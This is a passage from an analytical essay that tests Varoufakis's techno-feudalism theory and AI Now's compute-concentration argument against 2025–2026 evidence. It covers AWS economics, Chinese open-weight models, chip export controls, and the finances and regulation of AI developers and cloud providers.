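A good part of the $3 is probably rent, then, but Varoufakis counts all of it as rent. He also counts all of Amazon's cut, which he puts at up to 40%. Amazon's basic commission on most goods is between 8% and 15%, and sellers reach 40% when they also pay Amazon to store, deliver and advertise their goods. Storage and delivery cost Amazon money to provide, but the advertising looks more like rent, since sellers often buy it just to stay visible on a site they already pay to use.

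### Central banks and the rivalry with China

Varoufakis thinks central banks paid for cloud capital without meaning to (chapter 4). After the 2008 crisis they created trillions of dollars and channelled them to banks, while governments cut spending. Big companies saw that their customers had little to spend, and bought back their own shares instead of building factories. Share prices rose almost regardless of earnings. On 12 August 2020 Britain announced that national income had fallen by 20.4%, and London share prices rose by 2.3%, in his view because traders expected more central-bank money. Owners such as Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could borrow against their soaring shares to build cloud capital, and profit became "optional".

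This fits Tesla in its lean years better than it fits the richest platforms. Varoufakis points out that Amazon paid no corporate tax on €44 billion of European sales in 2020 because it declared no profit on them, but the company as a whole reported a $21 billion profit that year. Alphabet's operations brought in $65 billion in cash in 2020. It spent $22 billion on data centres and other equipment and $31 billion on buying back its own shares, as the traditional conglomerates in his account did. Cheap money surely helped these companies, but Alphabet could have paid for its data centres without it.

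After 2022, interest rates rose and the US central bank shrank its holdings, yet spending on data centres grew faster than before. Varoufakis had expected cloud capital to survive higher rates because it had already reached a critical mass. He may be right, but central-bank money would then explain only the platforms' earlier growth.

Chapter 6 applies the theory to the United States and China. Varoufakis argues that for decades the two countries' ruling classes had a "Dark Deal" in which Americans bought Chinese goods and Chinese capitalists put the dollars into American property, shares and government debt. Cloud capital upset this arrangement. A Chinese company has to make aluminium and ship it across the Pacific to earn dollars from it, whereas TikTok earns dollars from advertisements and spends almost nothing to show one more video. Chinese technology companies have also combined their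 platforms with financial services. People can send money through Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, and such systems could one day let them bypass the dollar. Other governments had more reason to want that after the US and its allies froze some $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

Varoufakis therefore sees American restrictions on Huawei, TikTok and chip exports as the defence of one "cloud fief" against another. This helps explain why Washington cared so much about a video app. A joint venture with majority American ownership took over TikTok's US app in January 2026. His view explains the chip restrictions less well, because China needs chips for training models and for weapons whether or not anybody collects cloud rent. The point about dollars is also weaker than it looks, because advertising money paid to a Chinese company adds to America's external deficit just as imported aluminium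 does.

### Whether the theory covers AI compute

A company that rents a thousand chips for a month pays for the use of machines, and the transaction does not modify its desires. Varoufakis accepts this in his ZNetwork essay, writing that when Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out server space, it is selling a commodity in the ordinary capitalist way.

Varoufakis partly takes this back in a note to the same essay. The critic Evgeny Morozov had pointed out that AWS makes most of Amazon's money. Varoufakis agrees, but replies that Uber, Airbnb, Meta and Palantir rent AWS's servers to run their own cloud capital, which makes the business a joint venture between owners of cloud capital.

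His first answer is better. AWS charges Uber for servers much as it charges a bank, and it takes no share of Uber's commissions. Uber's business doesn't determine what kind of business AWS is, just as selling steel to a casino doesn't put a firm in the gambling business. The classification matters because AWS earned about $40 billion of Amazon's $69 billion operating profit in 2024, so more than half the profit of his favourite example of a cloud fief came from a business that he himself classes as capitalist.

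The owners of compute may still collect plenty of rent, from scarce chips or from customers who cannot easily leave. But this is monopoly rent, which Varoufakis's appendix lists among the rents of capitalism. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) comes close to AI Now's argument when he compares hyperscalers to water companies. Laying several sets of pipes under one city makes no sense, and he argues that large economies of scale give a few companies the same control over AI. The comparison goes too far, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google and several smaller clouds compete for the same customers. It also does not depend on a theory of cloud capital.

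The theory has more to offer on chatbots, though Varoufakis has changed his mind about them. In chapter 5 he denied that companies sold access to ChatGPT as a commodity, arguing that they really wanted people's attention. By February 2026 he thought a ChatGPT subscription was a commodity, like a newspaper subscription or car insurance. In January 2025 he had written that DeepSeek had changed the global AI landscape, and he now believes it showed Big Tech that a start-up could wipe out the profits from selling AI overnight. He calls this side of AI a bubble, in which costs grow exponentially and subscription revenue grows roughly linearly. The leading developers' revenue has grown much faster than that, though so have their costs.

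He expects another side of AI, the personal assistant, to outlive the bubble. An assistant that talks like a person and remembers years of conversation could guide its user's purchases and let its owner charge the sellers. Giving it up would feel like a divorce, and it would be cloud capital in the full sense. Varoufakis (2025), in *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, had already complained that excitement over AI investment drew attention away from a more important change, the rise of a kind of capital that kills markets. Varoufakis (2026), in *Palantir and the New Order*, adds that the owners of this capital need an ideology, as financiers needed neoliberalism, and names it "techlordism".

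There are some signs of such assistants. In September 2025 OpenAI began to let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT and charged sellers a fee, which it said did not affect which products people saw. Alexa is a less encouraging precedent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Amazon lost more than $25 billion on its devices between 2017 and 2021. Varoufakis calls Alexa's losses an accounting mirage, arguing that the rents turn up elsewhere in Amazon's books and that accountants cannot trace them. But Amazon had tried to trace them with an internal measure of what customers spent after buying a device. Many people apparently used Alexa mostly for free things such as setting timers.

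### Is it still capitalism?

Morozov published *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* in 2022, before Varoufakis's book but after the idea of techno-feudalism had begun to circulate. He argues that Big Tech invests, produces and competes as capitalists do. He sees no great difficulty in treating Google as a regular capitalist firm, because it needs enormous amounts of capital to produce search results.

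Varoufakis accepts that the owners of cloud capital invest, and even calls them "capitalists-on-steroids". But he argues that search results are not commodities, because Google does not sell them. In his view, Google invests to gain power over people's attention, then charges the capitalists who do sell commodities. Google does, however, sell space beside the results to advertisers, who bid for it, and advertising brought in about four-fifths of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. Commercial television also gave its programmes away and sold advertisers its audience's attention, and Varoufakis counts that as capitalism. He thinks a machine that holds a conversation with each viewer is fundamentally different. It is a more powerful way to sell things, but it is hard to see why this improvement in advertising should end capitalism when earlier ones did not.

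Varoufakis argues that rivalry alone does not make a market. He points to medieval lords, who poached one another's peasants without creating a market, and to TikTok, which took users from Instagram without charging less. But he also says that firms in a market compete on quality, and people moved to TikTok because they liked what it showed them. Disney Plus, another of his examples, did charge less, launching in 2019 at $6.99 a month when Netflix's cheapest American plan cost $8.99.

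The historian Henry Snow objects that users are not serfs, since they leave platforms all the time. Varoufakis answers that Marxists have never put much weight on formal freedom, because a worker who is free to quit still needs a job. His reply is fair for an Uber driver who has borrowed to buy a car, but weaker for someone who is bored with Instagram.

Varoufakis agrees with other Marxists that monopoly and rent are as old as capitalism. David Ricardo warned about landlords' growing share two centuries ago, and the big industrial companies of the twentieth century used patents, advertising and friends in government to collect monopoly rents. Varoufakis also rejects the popular idea that data is the new land, because if it were, a law giving people property rights over their data would be enough to undo the whole transformation. He thinks the new element is capital that makes nothing for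 sale, grows through unpaid work and replaces markets. He concedes that whether this amounts to a new system is "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

The French economist Cédric Durand, whose book on techno-feudalism came out in 2020, puts less weight on changing people's behaviour than Varoufakis does. He stresses that control of data, software and other intangible assets makes other firms dependent and makes capturing value more rewarding than producing it. His version suits compute better, because an AI developer depends on its cloud supplier but is hardly manipulated by it.

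The strongest objection is that cloud rents are much smaller than Varoufakis claims. In chapter 5 he writes that by 2020 they accounted for "much of the developed world's aggregate net income". Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had a combined revenue of about $1.1 trillion that year, roughly 2% of the developed economies' output, and only part of revenue can be rent. Their combined profit was under $200 billion.

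In 2026 Varoufakis is more cautious and says that nobody can easily separate rents from profits. He adds that capitalism was still small when Adam Smith described it in the 1770s, and that Smith was right to see a great transformation coming. But most small sectors never take over an economy, so the comparison supports his case only if he can show that cloud rent is growing at the expense of other profits.

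Varoufakis argues that it is spreading to ordinary shops. His example is Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose software, he says, charges each shopper as much as they will pay and makes it impossible to compare prices. An investigation by Consumer Reports and other groups in December 2025 did find that Instacart showed people different prices for the same item, in some cases 23% apart. Instacart said the differences came from random tests, which it ended the same month.

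### A model of collapse

The ZNetwork essay includes a small mathematical model of what happens if the theory is right. Let π be the rate of profit in ordinary production and ρ the rate of cloud rent, meaning cloud rents divided by what platforms spend on machines and wages. Each has a threshold, π* and ρ*, and α and β are positive constants that set the speed of adjustment:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

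When cloud rent is above its threshold, capital leaves ordinary production for the platforms, and the producers who remain earn a higher rate of profit. When profit is above its threshold, too much cloud capital has accumulated, and its rate of return falls. Varoufakis compares cloud capital to a predator and ordinary production to its prey, but the equations reverse these roles, because high profits push cloud rent down and high cloud rents push profits up.

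The equations alone produce cycles that repeat for ever at the same size. Varoufakis predicts that both rates will instead sink towards zero, but this prediction depends on a further assumption that both thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates. His main reason for the assumption is that platforms replace paid work with unpaid work, which shrinks the spending that everybody's income depends on. He does not test any of this against data.

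### Owning the cloud collectively

Varoufakis thinks the trouble lies in who owns cloud capital, and he wants it owned collectively so that we can "own our minds individually" (chapter 7). Every employee of a company would have one share, which they could not sell, and one vote on everything from pay to strategy, so Bezos would have a single vote at Amazon. Panels of randomly chosen citizens would grade companies on their social worth, and a company with persistently low grades could lose its registration. App companies would have to pay people for their data, and people would pay small sums for apps, with help from a basic income from the central bank.

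Varoufakis expects companies with more than about 500 people to split up, because voting on everything would become unwieldy. It is hard to imagine the compute industry working this way. Chip plants are very expensive, and their builders could borrow from outsiders but not sell them shares. If hyperscalers are like water companies, breaking them into small cooperatives would lose the economies of scale, and 500 people who owned the only available cloud service would have a strong incentive to overcharge. Public ownership or regulated prices would be a more natural remedy.

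To win such changes, Varoufakis proposes "cloud mobilisation". Amazon's warehouse workers would strike for a day while customers around the world stayed off the website. He suggests that even a 10% fall in revenue might hurt the share price. A tenth of one day's sales in 2024, excluding AWS, which a shopping boycott would not affect, was about $145 million, or 0.02% of the company's revenue for the year, and many customers would order the next day. The plan is also hard to reconcile with his claim in chapter 3 that Amazon is worse than a monopoly because its customers cannot organise a boycott.

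In his February 2026 article, Varoufakis proposes more modest first steps. He would pass interoperability laws, which would let people change services without losing their contacts and data, and repeal laws that add to Big Tech's power. Public digital money and new property rights over data and cloud capital would come later. Interoperability is close to AI Now's demand that models work on any cloud, and of all his proposals it would most help a developer who wants to change cloud supplier.

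## Whether control of compute has brought dominance: the disputed points

Interoperability laws would matter less if companies could already get good AI without relying on the big American owners of compute. Chinese open-weight models are the best evidence that they can. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American businesses use these models. The two Republican chairmen concluded that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best American ones, and that no American developer offers a comparable open-weight model.

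### Chinese models on American servers

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The public found out only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

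Alibaba and Moonshot both give away models that compete with the products of much richer American firms, and Moonshot, unlike Alibaba, isn't a large cloud company. This counts against the view that whoever owns the most chips controls AI. The chairmen worry about lock-in and point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, but a business can keep using a model it has already downloaded. DoorDash told the investigators that one model would take six months to replace and that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

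But Airbnb still has to run Qwen on somebody's chips. A free model saves a company the fee it would have paid OpenAI or Anthropic, but not the cost of the servers. Open weights therefore threaten the model developers much more than the cloud companies, which can rent out a server whichever model it runs. Brennan and colleagues had already made a similar argument, that cloud owners gain from cheap models too.

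### How far Chinese developers can get with less compute

The Chinese developers also seem to need American chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused it of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

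Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They worked out how much heat each building's cooling equipment could remove, and so how much power the chips inside could draw, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips those were. The result was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2.

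Comparing single sites would be misleading if China had many medium-sized ones full of Chinese chips, but Huawei's output makes that unlikely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

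Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for large amounts of such access. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

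If those sources are right, compute is as much of a choke point as AI Now says, and the next year should provide a test. The critics' case will look stronger if Chinese developers fall further behind, and weaker if they keep up with fewer chips. The test won't isolate the effect of compute, because American laboratories have also become better at blocking distillation, which is partly why another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already delayed its next flagship model. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times that size.

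### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI still depend on the clouds

American developers can buy all the chips they can afford, but they still rent most of their compute. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had to tell investors about the risks to its business. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first when compute is short, and could learn about its business from its orders. All three are also Anthropic's competitors, investors and customers. AI Now had been complaining about the same conflicts of interest for years.

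Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or up to $750 billion with leased chips, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. One supplier, SpaceX, develops a rival model, Grok. SpaceX told its investors that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026).

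Still, Anthropic has some bargaining power. It spent years building software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms. It also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and has started to equip its own data centres in buildings that partners will run. But it still depends partly on Google and Amazon, which are among its largest infrastructure partners, with up to $35 billion in potential financing between them.

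OpenAI has been more dependent on a single company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft. Now that OpenAI also has other suppliers, the owners of compute can count on a lot of revenue from both laboratories, but they have limited control as long as they compete for the laboratories' business. AI Now would have a much stronger case if it could show that an owner had delayed a rival's model by withholding chips.

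### Who earns the money

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界, so the loss including that pay is closer to $13.5 billion. The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic and three owners or suppliers of compute. The periods differ, so the last column is the one to compare.

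| | Period | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −$1.09 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $16.3bn | $1.6bn (adjusted) | $0.10 |
| Google Cloud | 2025 | $59bn | $14bn | $0.24 |
| Amazon Web Services | 2025 | $129bn | $46bn | $0.35 |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | $216bn | $130bn | $0.60 |

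AI Now's picture of rich suppliers and struggling developers fits OpenAI well but Anthropic less well. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that Anthropic's official loss of $80 billion for the half-year came mostly from a non-cash charge, a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares. Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes both this charge and share-based pay, which is a real cost, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

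Anthropic's accounts also show that serving customers cost it only $2.4 billion in the half-year, about 15% of revenue, leaving a better margin than Nvidia makes on its chips. Anthropic then spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models. A developer can evidently earn a great deal from a good model, but it has to pay most of the gain to the owners of compute to have a good model next year.

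The owners also profit as shareholders. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stake. These paper gains could disappear if investors lost confidence in the developers.

### Rent or a temporary shortage

Nvidia's prices after the chip shortage should show how much of its profit is rent, which its margin does not show. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If the price is high only because TSMC can't make enough chips, new plants and rival designs will bring it down, perhaps to $20,000. The economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of temporary income "quasi-rent". If the price is high because customers can't switch from Nvidia's CUDA software, it will stay near $40,000 after the shortage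 ends.

The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October 2026 and late November, to $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The fall might be an early sign that supply is catching up with demand, but the new export rule may have caused part of it, because Asian data centres were then looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Ordinary cloud services offer better evidence of lasting rent, because a shortage of AI chips cannot explain their high returns or low switching rates. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned more on their cloud businesses than their cost of capital, the return investors require, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year.

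Cloud profits also depend on how long the chips last. If a company spreads $30 billion of chips over six years, it charges $5 billion a year against profit. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the true cost is $10 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its profits. A few years of plentiful supply would show how much of the reported profit was real and how much came from rent.

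### Whether the argument needs AI to be overhyped

In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote of AI that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon". This was wrong within a year. By 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. These customers were paying several times what it cost to serve them.

Brennan and colleagues also cited research showing that AI often fails at basic tasks in real-life use. This now looks wrong as a general judgment of the technology. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it in "The Mathocalypse". In November, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

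AI models still make basic mistakes, but less often than they did. In November 2026, Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. A benefits office that uses AI to decide thousands of claims needs it to be consistently right, so AI Now's warnings about such uses hold up better than its view of what AI can do.

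AI Now has been slow to adjust. In 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model "a marketing post", according to AI Now's press page. Anthropic had held the model back because of its hacking skills, and Khlaaf fairly objected that outsiders could not check the company's claims. But by September an American developer had reported that a Chinese open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, which suggests that Mythos's ability was real.

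AI could still turn out to be a bubble. Britain's railways were useful, but many people who invested in them in the 1840s lost their money. By Tully's count, about $441 billion of Anthropic's commitments are non-cancellable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which is an annual rate of $68 billion. It can meet those commitments if it keeps growing quickly, but it would be in trouble if growth stopped.

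Brennan and colleagues say their case against the industry holds whether or not AI works well. More capable AI could strengthen the part about concentration. To do more research, a company normally has to hire more researchers, who may resign and start a competitor. If AI can do the research, the company can buy chips instead, and the richest owner of compute can make the fastest progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

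Capable AI might also discover methods that need far less compute, and competitors might copy them quickly. As AI takes over more research, it will become clear which effect is larger from whether the best-equipped companies pull away from the rest. Either way, useful AI is a problem for AI Now's political programme, because the public would lose little from a moratorium on data centres if AI is mostly hype, but a lot if AI speeds up medicine and science.

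### Whether companies or governments are in charge

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice. Having Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors did not protect Anthropic. The episode does not fit Varoufakis's view that Washington is defending American cloud fiefs against Chinese ones, because Washington was acting against an American company. The November rule on remote access also restricts American firms by limiting who can rent their chips.

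The European Union has had strong powers on paper since 2 August 2026. *The Next Web* reported that month that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $50 billion, 3% would be about $1.5 billion. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon show how willing it is to use these powers.

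Governments have had much less success changing who owns what. Brennan and colleagues counted the American antitrust cases against Google and Meta as major legal wins, but both later went badly for the government. In September 2025 a judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal refused to make it sell Chrome, partly because he thought generative AI had brought new competition. He did ban exclusive distribution contracts and order Google to share some search data. AI Now replied that he had failed to examine the wider AI market. Two months later another judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved Meta held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. In Britain, the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, but it imposed no remedies itself.

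Companies have sometimes used their control over technology to punish or restrain customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Both decisions show power over customers, one of which was part of a state's army. But a company can have such power without owning much compute. In June 2025 Anthropic, which owned hardly any, cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf.

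Companies have also changed government policy, though not always for long. In the summer of 2025, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China on condition that it hand over 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator then banned companies from buying the chip. Anthropic was less successful with Washington. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that months later the company still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

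On this evidence, a determined government can overrule any one of these companies, at least on what it sells and to whom. AI Now can accept that, because it does not think companies and the state are always opponents. Myers West argued in October 2025 that the US government was hindering healthier competition in AI. The administration that took two models off the market has also offered the industry federal land for data centres. AI Now's claim of political dominance would be much harder to defend if a government forced Amazon, Microsoft or Google to give up its cloud business or its stakes in AI developers.
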